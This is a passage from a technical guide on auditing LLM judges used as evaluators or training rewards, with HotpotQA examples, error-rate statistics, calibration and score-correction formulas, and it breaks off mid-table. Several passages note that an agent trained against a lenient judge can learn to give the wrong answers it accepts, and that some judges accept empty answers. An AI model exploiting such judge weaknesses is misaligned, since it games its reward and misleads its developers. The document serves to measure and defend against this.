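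A worked example with synthetic data in the same paper shows how this can happen. A judge scores two versions of a system that writes feedback on practice interviews. The second version is truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its feedback is shorter and the judge favours length, so the judge scores it 0.08 points lower than the first. Yet the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.83 with human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of that agreement comes from the judge's ability to tell good feedback from bad within each version.

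The false-accept and false-reject rates are more informative than *J*, which combines them and hides which is larger, and the later corrections need both rates. A judge with a false-accept rate of 5% and a false-reject rate of 20% has a *J* of 0.75, as does a judge with the two rates swapped. Both would shrink a difference between agents by the same amount, but the second would reward four times as many of an agent's wrong answers during training. The false-accept rate is also an average over different kinds of wrong answers. At 20%, the judge might accept one in five of every kind, or nearly all of one kind and almost none of the others.

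### Computing the intervals

The intervals for agreement and for the two error rates are Wilson intervals, which Arawjo recommends for proportions from small samples. If a share *p* of *n* answers has some property, the interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives similar results for large samples but fails when errors are rare. If a judge accepts none of 30 wrong answers, the familiar formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the audit had proved the judge perfect. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 11%.

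Many researchers instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the result varies. In Arawjo's simulations, the usual bootstrap intervals were too narrow for nearly every kind of data with fewer than 100 items. In one test with real data, 95% bootstrap intervals for the difference between two prompts on 20 items contained the true difference only 88% of the time.

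The judge gap needs a different formula because the judge and exact match marked the same answers, and only their disagreements affect the gap. If the judge alone accepted *b* answers and exact match alone accepted *c*, the gap's standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. In the invented audit this is √65/500, or 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.2 points on each side (1.96 standard errors). The two error rates in *J* come from separate sets of answers, one wrong and one correct, so the testers can calculate the standard error of *J* by adding the squared standard errors of the two rates and taking the square root.

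All these intervals measure only sampling error, which is how much the results might change with another 500 questions, and they are calculated as if exact match were right. In the same invented audit, human review of the disagreements lowered the false-accept rate to 9.1% and the gap to 2.8 points, both well outside the intervals in the table. A larger sample would narrow the intervals but would not move them closer to the reviewed values.

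### How many answers to label

The precision of the false-accept rate depends on the number of wrong answers in the audit, and correct answers add nothing to it. To estimate a rate *p* to within *w* on either side, the testers need roughly 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*² answers of the relevant kind. For a false-accept rate of about 20%, this gives the following sizes:

| Precision | Wrong answers needed | Audit size if the agent is 40% correct | Audit size if the agent is 80% correct |
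|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 104 | 310 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 410 | 1,230 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 1,139 | 3,415 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many answers. Auditing a better agent also takes more questions, because it gives fewer wrong answers per hundred. An audit with enough questions at the start of a training run may therefore have too few by the end.

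Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels for each system, with a hard minimum of 15. These figures are for correcting an average score and are much too low for measuring an error rate. If an agent answers 40% of questions correctly, about 18 of its 30 labeled answers are wrong. If the judge accepts 4 of those 18, the Wilson interval for the false-accept rate is 9% to 45%.

An audit also needs a minimum number of labeled answers to support a strong claim, even if the judge makes no errors on them. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster et al., 2026) derives such a minimum for a method that flags agents' runs when they seem likely to fail. Guaranteeing with confidence 1 − *δ* that the method wrongly flags at most a share *α* of successful runs requires at least log *δ*/log(1 − *α*) labeled successful runs, which is 59 when *δ* and *α* are both 5%. The same reasoning applies to an audit. A judge that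 wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers would still accept 59 correct answers in a row about 5% of the time, so a perfect result on fewer than 59 can't rule that judge out. Showing that the false-accept rate is below 5% likewise requires at least 59 wrong answers.

On HotpotQA, the testers can choose the mix of correct and wrong answers in advance. Exact match is quick to compute, so they can run it on every answer and then draw, say, 250 that it accepts and 250 that it rejects. The false-accept and false-reject rates stay unbiased, but the judge gap and agreement in this sample no longer estimate their values on the agent's full set of answers. To recover the gap, the testers combine the two rates using the agent's accuracy *x* on the full set: gap = false-accept rate × (1 − *x*) − false-reject rate × *x*. With the invented rates and an accuracy of 40%, this gives 12 − 2 = 10 points again.

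Reviewing the disagreements by hand takes the most effort, and that effort grows more slowly than you might expect from the table. If the agent answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge has the invented error rates, the judge and exact match disagree on about 8% of answers. In an audit of 1,230 answers, a reviewer would then read about 98 disagreements, plus the random sample of agreements.

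### Several answers to one question

These sample sizes are valid only if the answers are independent, which they aren't when the agent answers the same question several times, as it does in GRPO training. If the judge has wrongly learned that Andrew Wood's earlier band was Mother Love Bone, it will accept that answer every time the agent gives it. Five such acceptances come from the same flaw in the judge, so counting them as five separate errors makes the audit look more precise than it is.

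If the audit has *m* answers per question and *r* is the correlation between the judge's errors on the same question, *n* answers are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If the 500 invented answers came from 100 questions with five answers each, and *r* were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 167 independent answers. The interval for agreement would widen from about 3 points on each side to about 5. The experiment by Kim and colleagues produced 38,400 answers per model through repeated attempts, but those answers cover only 300 questions, which limits how precisely they can measure a judge's performance on HotpotQA in general.

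Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show how much treating related questions as independent can change a conclusion. They compared ways of choosing evidence for a system that answers questions about scientific papers, with a judge picking the better of two answers. The questions came in groups of 20 on the same combination of topics, with 10 groups in each of two fields. A test that treated the questions as independent made all four main comparisons look significant. When they took the groups into account, only one stayed significant after a correction for running four tests. Repeated answers to one question would probably be even more alike than answers to the different questions in these groups.

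The usual solution is to resample whole questions, keeping all of a question's answers together, and see how much the measures vary. Pagadala and colleagues compute most of their intervals this way, with 10,000 resamples. This resampling works less well when there are few groups. In one of the comparisons by Chacón Sartori and García, simple resampling of the 10 groups gave a *p*-value of 0.025, while two methods better suited to small numbers of groups gave 0.052 and 0.059. One of those two methods is an exact test, which flips the signs of the groups' results in all 1,024 possible combinations and counts how many give a result at least as large as the real one.

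For a HotpotQA audit, it is easier to take one answer per question. The dataset has plenty of questions and the answer key covers all of them, so a second answer to the same question rarely adds as much as a first answer to a new one. If the testers need several answers per question to study the judge inside a GRPO group, they should report the number of questions alongside the number of answers, and keep all the answers to a question on the same side of the split between tuning and audit.

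### Judges that give a score

A judge that gives a score between 0 and 1 needs other measures. The simplest is mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the oracle's. Rank correlation compares how the two scores order the answers, and is 1 if the orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. When the oracle only marks answers right or wrong, most answers are tied, so researchers usually prefer the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the AUC equals (1 + *J*)/2, so the invented judge's *J* of 0.75 gives an AUC of 0.875.

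Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how accurate the scores are as probabilities. The testers sort the answers into bins by score and, in each bin, take the absolute difference between the average score and the share of answers that are correct. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is 0 for perfectly calibrated scores, but it will be above 0 by chance when each bin has only a few answers. It also depends on the choice of bins.

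A judge can do well on ranking and badly on calibration, or the other way round. Consider two more invented judges that score 500 answers, of which 200 are correct:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the 200 correct answers | 0.9 for all | 0.5 for 125, 0.3 for 75 |
| Scores for the 300 wrong answers | 0.7 for all | 0.5 for 125, 0.3 for 175 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.20 |
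| AUC | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Judge A separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its average score is 0.78 for an agent that is right 40% of the time. Judge B's average is exactly 0.40, and half of the answers it scores 0.5 are correct, but it barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. Mean absolute error is the same for both, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

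Judge B is better for estimating an agent's accuracy, while Judge A is better for picking the best of several answers and for GRPO. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so scores of 0.9 and 0.7 produce the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. Judge A would also make a perfect accept/reject judge with a threshold of 0.8, but it would accept everything with a threshold of 0.5. The testers should set the threshold on the tuning questions and measure the judge's error rates on the held-out ones.

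Milder versions of this contrast occur in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues measured several verifiers, models that predict from an agent's work in progress whether the agent will succeed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one verifier had an AUC of 0.692 and an ECE of 0.184. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, a different verifier ranked the agent's work less well (AUC 0.602) but was much better calibrated (ECE 0.053).

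Good calibration doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a perfectly calibrated verifier that scores 99% of cases at 0.005 and the rest at 0.5. Rejecting everything below 0.01 would lose about half of the correct cases, rather than the roughly 1% someone might expect, because correct cases are so rare here that about half of them are scored 0.005.

### Two published audits with very different results

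The paper by Sadhuka and colleagues also covers HotpotQA. The agent could search Wikipedia, look things up and submit an answer. After each step, Claude Haiku 3.5 saw the question and the agent's tool calls, but not the reference answer, and estimated the probability that the agent would succeed. These probabilities had an AUC of 0.654 and an ECE of 0.137. An accept/reject judge with the same AUC would have a *J* of about 0.31.

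That is a weak result, but it understates how well the model would judge finished answers. The two figures are averages over every step of every run, so they include predictions the verifier made before the agent had submitted an answer. The paper also doesn't state how it decided which HotpotQA answers were correct. If it used exact match, some of the verifier's apparent errors would be cases where it accepted a correct answer that was worded differently from the reference.

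The rule for turning scores into decisions also made a large difference. A simple rule that stopped a run when the verifier's score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the failing runs but also stopped 60% of the successful ones, for a *J* of 0.24. Sadhuka and colleagues' method uses a few hundred labelled runs to learn which sequences of scores are typical of failure, then sets its threshold on other labelled runs. With the same scores, it caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones, for a *J* of 0.47. An audit of raw scores can therefore make a judge look less useful than it would be with a better decision rule.

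The November 2026 paper by Pagadala and colleagues reports much higher agreement. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, each marked 1,770 outcomes that a strict string-matching program had already marked. The possible marks were correct, a repeat of a wrong answer the researchers had planted in the conversation, or anything else.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 1,770 outcomes | 96.6% | 95.9% |
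| Kappa, three marks | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Kappa, correct against not correct | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on the 1,515 outcomes that the program could parse | 98.2% | 98.2% |

Most of the disagreements came from responses that the judges could read but the program could not parse, such as answers in bold. Most of the others were correct answers in a different form from the reference answer. So the judges were probably right in many of the cases counted as their errors. But nobody checked the labels by hand, so the audit can't show how often the judges and the program were both wrong.

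These 1,770 outcomes come from BrowseComp-Plus, not HotpotQA. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 difficult research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The paper's counts of responses and episodes imply that the outcomes cover only about 26 of those questions, which several models answered many times under different conditions. An interval that treated the outcomes as independent would be far too narrow.

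Kappa and AUC are on different scales, but they can be compared roughly. When a judge and an oracle accept the same share of answers, kappa equals *J*. The judges in the second audit therefore had a *J* of about 0.95 for deciding whether an answer was correct, against roughly 0.31 for the verifier on HotpotQA. The main reason for the difference is almost certainly that the judges were given the reference answer and its aliases, and had to decide whether a finished response agreed with them. The verifier had to predict whether an agent would find an answer that the verifier was not given. It was also an older model, which may explain part of the difference.

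The dataset probably matters less, because when Badshah and colleagues gave a GPT-4 judge the reference answers on HotpotQA, its results were much closer to those of the second audit than to those of the first. A judge that scores finished HotpotQA answers without a reference has an easier task than the verifier but a harder one than the judges that saw the reference. Neither audit tested such a judge, so a developer who plans to use one as a reward should measure its error rates directly rather than borrow a figure from either paper.

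## Finding out which wrong answers the judge accepts

A judge is especially dangerous as a reward if it often accepts one kind of wrong answer and almost never accepts the others, because an agent can learn to give the kind it accepts. To find this pattern, the testers can sort the wrong answers in the audit by kind and calculate the false-accept rate for each.

In the invented audit of 500 HotpotQA answers, human review of the disagreements left 264 wrong answers, and the judge accepted 24 of them. Suppose the testers sort the 264 by what is wrong with them:

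| Wrong answer | Number | Accepted | False-accept rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a step on the way to the answer, such as Mother Love Bone | 60 | 15 | 25% | 16% to 37% |
| Names something else of the right kind, such as an unrelated band | 104 | 6 | 6% | 3% to 12% |
| Says "yes" for "no", or the reverse | 20 | 3 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Names the wrong kind of thing, such as a year | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 5% |
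| All wrong answers | 264 | 24 | 9% | 6% to 13% |

Near misses like Mother Love Bone make up less than a quarter of the wrong answers but 15 of the 24 false accepts. Unrelated names make up a quarter of the false accepts, but only because the agent gives so many of them. The rate at which the judge accepts each kind of wrong answer therefore matters more here than the count.

Published audits show even larger differences between groups. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to flag cases where a flight-booking agent broke its rules, and two people checked a sample. The judge's flags were right 65% of the time for a rule about mentioning premium options, 12% of the time for a rule about suggesting round trips, and never for a rule about getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Overall agreement with the human labels was 39.6%, which shows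 that the judge is poor but not which rules need a different check.

A breakdown can also show which type of error causes a weak result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports results for an automatic scorer that settles some cases by fixed rules and sends the rest to an LLM judge. It was tested on 550 cases labeled by another language model. The false-alarm rate was almost the same for both routes, 14% for the rules and 13% for the judge, but the rules missed 19% of the true positives while the judge missed 51%.

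### What to sort the answers by

Before sorting the false accepts, the testers should remove those where the judge was right and exact match was wrong. One HotpotQA question asks which league Kevin Olekaibe's team competes in, and the answer key lists "NBA G League". In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), a judge accepted "NBA Development League", the league's former name. If an audit counts many such cases as errors, the judge will look lenient about organisations even though it is only accepting their aliases.

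The table lists five useful ways to sort the remaining answers, with a likely explanation for each pattern and a way to test it.

| The false-accept rate is higher for | Likely explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| one answer type, such as dates | the judge can't check these facts from memory | give it the retrieved passages and have it mark the answers again |
| long answers | the judge gives credit for the explanation, or for a right name among several | have it mark only the extracted final answer |
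| comparison questions | the judge is guessing between two plausible options | ask it the question without showing it an answer |
| hard questions | the judge doesn't know the answer either | compare the rate where its own answer is right and where it is wrong |
| one model's answers | the judge favours that model's style, or the model makes more plausible mistakes | rewrite all the answers in one format and mark them again |

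HotpotQA labels its comparison questions, such as whether Loudspeakers or Marcy Playground formed first. It also labels difficulty, but rates every question in its development and test sets as hard. The testers therefore need another measure of difficulty, such as how often the agent succeeds over several attempts.

A judge can be about as accurate on long answers as on short ones. In a small check in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), the judge was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Length tends to vary with the model that wrote the answer, so it helps to compare long and short answers from the same model.

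A judge can also misgrade answers that are more or less specific than the reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, found that its judge often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, and tended to reject answers that gave more detail than a brief reference. On HotpotQA, the same judge might accept "a rock band" when the key names the band, and reject a full date when the key has only the year.

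With 24 false accepts, the testers can compare three or four groups, but twenty groups would be too small to compare. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports more false alarms on explanatory questions than on yes/no questions, but it used only 33 items for this comparison. Testers who try many groupings will also find some differences by chance, so they should choose the main groupings in advance and check any surprising pattern on new questions.

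### Judges with and without the answer key

False-accept rates differ most depending on what the judge can see. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested this with 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, whose answers they computed from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems, which all used Qwen3-14B but looked up information in different ways, answered every question. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct. Three judges marked the answers under three conditions. The *J* column in the table is calculated from the two error rates.

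| Judge | Judge sees | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | *J* | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 | 20.1% |
| | retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 | 20.8% |
| | question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.58 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.73 | 25.2% |
| | retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.29 | 36.0% |
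| | question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.13 | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.76 | 32.5% |
| | retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.30 | 31.7% |
| | question and answer only | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.20 | 62.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was almost perfect when it had the answer key. The task was unusually clear, because the judge also received a rule for how close a numerical answer had to be to the correct one. Without the key, it accepted about one in nine wrong answers and rejected nearly a third of the correct ones.

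Retrieved material helped the two Qwen judges but not Opus, whose *J* stayed at 0.58. Many of the questions ask for a median or a trend across hundreds of papers, which a judge can't check from eight passages. The passages should help more on HotpotQA, where two articles usually contain all the necessary facts, as long as the agent found both. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* offers some support for this. When given the source text, all three of its judges improved, from 0.19–0.22 to 0.34–0.48 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms.

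Whether a judge overstates accuracy depends on how often the agent is right as well as on the judge's error rates. With the key, Qwen3-14B rejected 16.6% of the correct answers and accepted only 10.3% of the wrong ones, but there were about 3,606 wrong answers and only 924 correct ones. It therefore accepted about 371 wrong answers and rejected about 153 correct ones, which raised the reported accuracy from 20.4% to 25.2%. With the same error rates, the judge would overstate the accuracy of any agent that is right less than about 38% of the time and understate it for any better agent. For example, an agent that is right 60% of the time would appear to score 54%.

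The errors also depended on which system had answered. When Opus saw only the question and answer, it accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the one system that could query the database, but 6% to 11% of those from the systems that only searched papers. It put the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, but the true figure was 52.6%. Some of the mistakes were in the query, such as computing a mean instead of a median, and could not be detected from the answer alone. When Opus saw the queries and their results, it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers. Opus marked answers in batches, and most batches came from a single system, so its marks within a batch may have influenced each other.

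The Qwen judges had a different weakness. Without the key, Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of the wrong answers from the system that looked nothing up, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Both ranked this system first, although its accuracy was the lowest of the six at 4.2%. Qwen3-14B had generated these answers using only what it learned in training, so a judge that had learned similar information probably had little basis for rejecting them. A single false-accept rate for all six systems would have hidden this weakness, and the rate can differ in the same way between versions of one agent.

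Even on simple questions about a single figure in a single paper, Opus accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers when it judged without the answer key. A paper may report results for dozens of solar cells, and a system can easily take a real number from the wrong cell, which produces a near miss like the Mother Love Bone answer.

### When the judge remembers a different answer

An answer key helps less when the judge relies on its memory instead. In the swapped-reference experiment described earlier, judges often rejected answers that matched a false reference, and a further test by Lee and colleagues suggests that memory was the cause. For questions that a judge had answered differently from the key, they used the judge's own answer as the replacement reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer. The drop was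 also larger when the false reference was a famous person, and for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly.

Larger models were not consistently better, but reasoning before answering seemed to help. On the SciQ science questions, random swaps lowered the accuracy of Qwen-3-30B by 49.3 points and that of its "thinking" version by 13.8. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the drop from 22.0 to 17.8 points when the false references were plausible, but raised it from 48.7 to 66.2 when they were random. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced the drop for random swaps, but only to 34.1 points.

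HotpotQA asks mostly about stable facts from Wikipedia, so a judge is likely to lean strongly toward its own answer. If that answer is wrong and the judge has the key, the main risk is that it rejects a correct answer. Without the key, the greater risk is that it accepts a wrong answer that matches its own. The testers can measure this by having the judge answer each question in a separate call and comparing its answers with the key. If most false accepts are on questions the judge gets wrong, rewording the prompt probably won't help much, but retrieved passages or a judge that answers more of these questions correctly might.

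### Lenient and strict judges

Several studies find that judges err mainly by accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. They tested five pairs of models in four formats, which varied in whether the judge also saw arguments from the solution's author or from a critic. False accepts made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 combinations. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar but weaker pattern in small judges, with false accepts making up 60% to 65% of errors for the three best. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that some judges even accept answers with no content.

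When most answers are correct, the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts can understate how lenient it is. In one of the programming conditions, about 26% of the solutions were wrong, and the judge accepted a wrong solution in 8.7% of all cases. That is about a third of the wrong solutions, even though the judge had read arguments from a critic that was free to agree or disagree with the author. It rejected fewer than 5% of the correct solutions.

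In all six exceptions in the study by Elasky and colleagues, either the judge was the weakest one or a strong judge saw the solution without any arguments. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged logic puzzles without arguments, it wrongly rejected 21.0% of all solutions and wrongly accepted 16.0%. When the solution's author also defended it, false rejects fell to 2.5% and false accepts rose to 27.7%. An explanation can therefore help a judge recognise a correct answer but also make a wrong one more convincing. A HotpotQA judge that reads the agent's reasoning may have the same problem, so the testers should compare its marks with and without that reasoning.

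A review of the transcripts suggests that false accepts and false rejects have different causes. Judges that accepted wrong solutions had usually checked too little, for example by testing the author's rule only on the author's own examples. Judges that rejected correct solutions had often worked out a wrong rule themselves and argued for it. This evidence is tentative because another language model labelled the transcripts and no person checked the labels.

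Other judges reject too much. Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, compared three judges with the majority view of three attorneys on 341 grading criteria for legal answers. All three made more false rejects than false accepts. The paper gives these errors as shares of all 341 items, but the attorneys passed 67.7% of the items, so it is possible to work out the two error rates:

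| Judge | False accepts, of all items | False rejects, of all items | False-accept rate | False-reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% | 7.0% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 9.7% | 9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 10.3% | 10% | 15% |

Gemini and Claude are strict by either measure. GPT-5.4 made more false rejects than false accepts, but only because most items were good. It accepted a larger share of bad items than it rejected of good ones, the reverse of Qwen3-14B in the solar-cell study. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 partly because its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. That is a good reason to use it for benchmark scores, but if it were used as a reward, GPT-5.4's higher false-accept rate might matter more.

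Some judges are too strict because they require a fuller answer. In *RUMBA* (2026), a linguist sorted 77 errors made by a judge called POLLUX. The judge had marked a correct answer as incomplete in 19 of them and as plainly wrong in only 2. On HotpotQA, prompting the judge to accept a bare name as a complete answer should prevent some of these errors.

In the solar-cell study, Qwen3-8B was lenient with the key and Opus was strict without it, so having the key doesn't reliably make a judge strict or lenient. Developers should therefore measure both rates for their own judge instead of assuming LLM judges are lenient.

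### Why a second judge is a weak check

Accepting an answer only if two judges both accept it would be cheaper than human review. This works well if their errors are independent. If each judge accepts 20% of wrong answers, both would then accept only 4% of them. But two judges that learned from similar text may both accept Mother Love Bone as the right answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. By the same formula that discounts repeated answers to one question, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones.

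If the two invented judges had the same correlation on wrong answers, both would accept about 10% of them. The second judge would still halve the false-accept rate, but it would miss about half of the first judge's false accepts and add some false rejects of its own.

A second judge can share the first judge's errors even if it is a different model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Ignoring these shared errors can also make weak evidence look strong. On samples of 100 pairs of answers, a test that counted every vote as independent found a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

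A second judge is still useful for choosing which answers people should review, since at least one judge must be wrong when the two disagree. Agreement doesn't prove that both are right, so people need to check a sample of those answers too. A second judge that is given different information, such as the retrieved passages, may catch more errors than one with similar training, but only an audit against labelled answers can confirm this.

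### Calibrating within many groups

If a judge gives numerical scores, the testers can try to correct them separately for each group of answers. Suppose a judge scores 200 answers at 0.8 and 160 are correct, so the score is calibrated overall. If 90 of the 100 short answers are correct but only 70 of the 100 long ones, the score is too low for the short answers and too high for the long ones. Correcting for length changes the score to 0.9 for short answers and 0.7 for long ones.

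Correcting scores for one grouping at a time can make them less accurate for another, since the same answer may be long, about a date and written by a particular model. Multicalibration aims to correct all the groups together by requiring the average score to match the true rate, within a small tolerance, in every group and in every band of scores within that group.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this to judges that choose the better of two answers. Its method, CallM, takes the judge's score and a numerical representation of how the two answers differ. It uses human preferences as labels to search for groups of answer pairs whose scores are too high or too low, then adjusts those scores. Users don't have to define the groups in advance, but the method's guarantee covers a group only if the representation captures the judge's errors in that group.

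Across five datasets, CallM reduced calibration error by a median of about 64% for answer order, 60% for answer length and 46% for whether the answers came from the judge's own model family. The best results from the other methods were about 36%, 22% and 31%. Telling CallM which answers were longer reduced the length error by about another third on average. The judge's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Ordinary calibration can't change how a judge ranks answers if it applies the same increasing function to every score, but group corrections can.

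These results may not carry over to a HotpotQA audit. CallM needs many labels, and it worked best on the large datasets. Its remaining error for answer order was 2.8% on the largest dataset (73,900 pairs) and 13.4% on the smallest (709 pairs). An audit of 500 answers would be even smaller, with only a few labels for each rare group. The paper also tests only comparisons between two answers and leaves the scoring of single answers to future work.

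The labels also limit what calibration can do. If they come from exact match, the method will learn to lower the scores of correct answers written as full sentences. It also can't separate right answers from wrong ones without an input that distinguishes them. If a judge gives Malfunkshun and Mother Love Bone the same high score, and the method's other inputs are the same for both, calibration will lower both scores equally.

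## Correcting an average score with the audit

Suppose the agent from the invented audit answers 5,000 more HotpotQA questions, and the judge accepts 54% of its answers. In the audit, the judge's average was 10 points above the exact-match average, so 54% is probably too high. Two formulas, the Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference (PPI), use the audit's counts to estimate the average score the oracle would have given the new answers.

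Of the 500 audited answers, the judge accepted 60 that exact match rejected, and rejected 10 that exact match accepted. A script could also compute exact match for the other 5,000 answers, so there is no need to estimate it. The correction formulas are useful when the oracle is expensive, as with human review. But because the script can produce the true figure on HotpotQA, testers can use that benchmark to check how close a corrected score comes to it.

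### Two estimates from one table

The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. As explained earlier, the judge's acceptance rate is the false-accept rate plus *J* times the true accuracy. Solving for the accuracy gives

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false-accept rate) / *J*.

The audit's false-accept rate was 60/300, or 20%, and its *J* was 0.75, so the estimate is (0.54 − 0.20)/0.75, or 45.3%.

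PPI subtracts the judge gap that the testers measured in the audit:

accuracy = acceptance rate − judge gap.

The gap was (60 − 10)/500, or 10 points, so the estimate is 44.0%. Testers who used only the 500 labels would report 200/500, or 40.0%.

Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's two error rates to be the same on the 5,000 answers as in the audit, but the share of correct answers can differ, so it works with an audit of 250 correct and 250 wrong answers even if the agent is right far more or less than half the time. PPI requires the audit to be a random sample from the same population as the 5,000 answers. It needs no assumption about how the judge errs, because a random sample will contain each kind of error in about the right proportion.

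Suppose the 5,000 questions are easier than the audited ones, so that the agent gets 60% right, and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would accept 65% of the answers. Rogan–Gladen would recover the true 60%, but PPI would give 55%, because it would still subtract 10 points when the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the agent's accuracy had shrunk to 5. If the error rates had changed as well, both formulas would usually be wrong. The agent may also have changed since the audit. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that Rogan–Gladen can then make close comparisons worse if it uses the judge's error rates on the old version of the agent.

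Any errors in the oracle also affect both estimates. With the labels produced after humans reviewed the disagreements, the false-accept rate was 9.1%, *J* was 0.87 and the gap was 2.8 points. Rogan–Gladen would then give 51.8% and PPI 51.2%. In this example, using a better oracle changes the estimate by about 7 points, compared with about 1 point for using a different formula.

### Why the two estimates differ

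The judge accepted 50% of the audited answers and 54% of the new ones. If it had accepted 50% both times, both formulas would give 40.0%, the same as the labels. They differ only in what they do with the extra 4 points. Each estimate can be written as

accuracy = 40% + weight × (54% − 50%).

The weight is 0 for the labels alone, 1 for PPI, and 1/*J* = 1.33 for Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen scales up the 4 points because an imperfect judge makes real differences in accuracy look smaller. A tuned version of PPI, explained below, has a weight of 0.65 here.

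| Method | Weight | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 40.0% | 2.2 points | 35.7% to 44.3% | 500 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.65 | 42.6% | 1.6 points | 39.6% to 45.7% | about 980 |
| PPI | 1 | 44.0% | 1.8 points | 40.6% to 47.4% | about 775 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 45.3% | 2.1 points | 41.1% to 49.5% | about 525 |

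The right weight depends on what caused the extra 4 points. They may be due to chance, since two random samples of these sizes would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time. In that case the audit happened to include slightly too few answers that the judge accepts, and tuned PPI makes the best adjustment. If instead the new questions are easier and the error rates haven't changed, scaling the difference up, as Rogan–Gladen does, is correct.

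The agent may also be no better on the new questions than it was in the audit. If its accuracy were still 40% but the judge's false-accept rate had risen from 20% to 26.7%, the judge would also accept 54% of the answers. We can't tell from the judge's marks which explanation is right. Knowing how the testers chose the audit sample helps more, and so does labelling a few of the new answers.

### Why 5,000 judge marks add so little

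The standard error of an estimate is the square root of its variance, and each source of uncertainty adds to that variance. Let *a* be the judge's acceptance rate on the *N* new answers. The variance of PPI is then

*a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + (standard error of the judge gap)².

The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's average. The second is the uncertainty in the judge gap, which has a standard error of 1.6 points by the formula given earlier.

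For Rogan–Gladen, let *f* be the false-accept rate, measured on *n*₀ wrong answers, and *r* the false-reject rate, measured on *n*₁ correct ones. If *x* is the estimated accuracy, the variance is approximately

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*N* + (1 − *x*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *x*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁] / *J*².

The table shows these terms for the invented case, in squared percentage points.

| Source of uncertainty | Labels alone | PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
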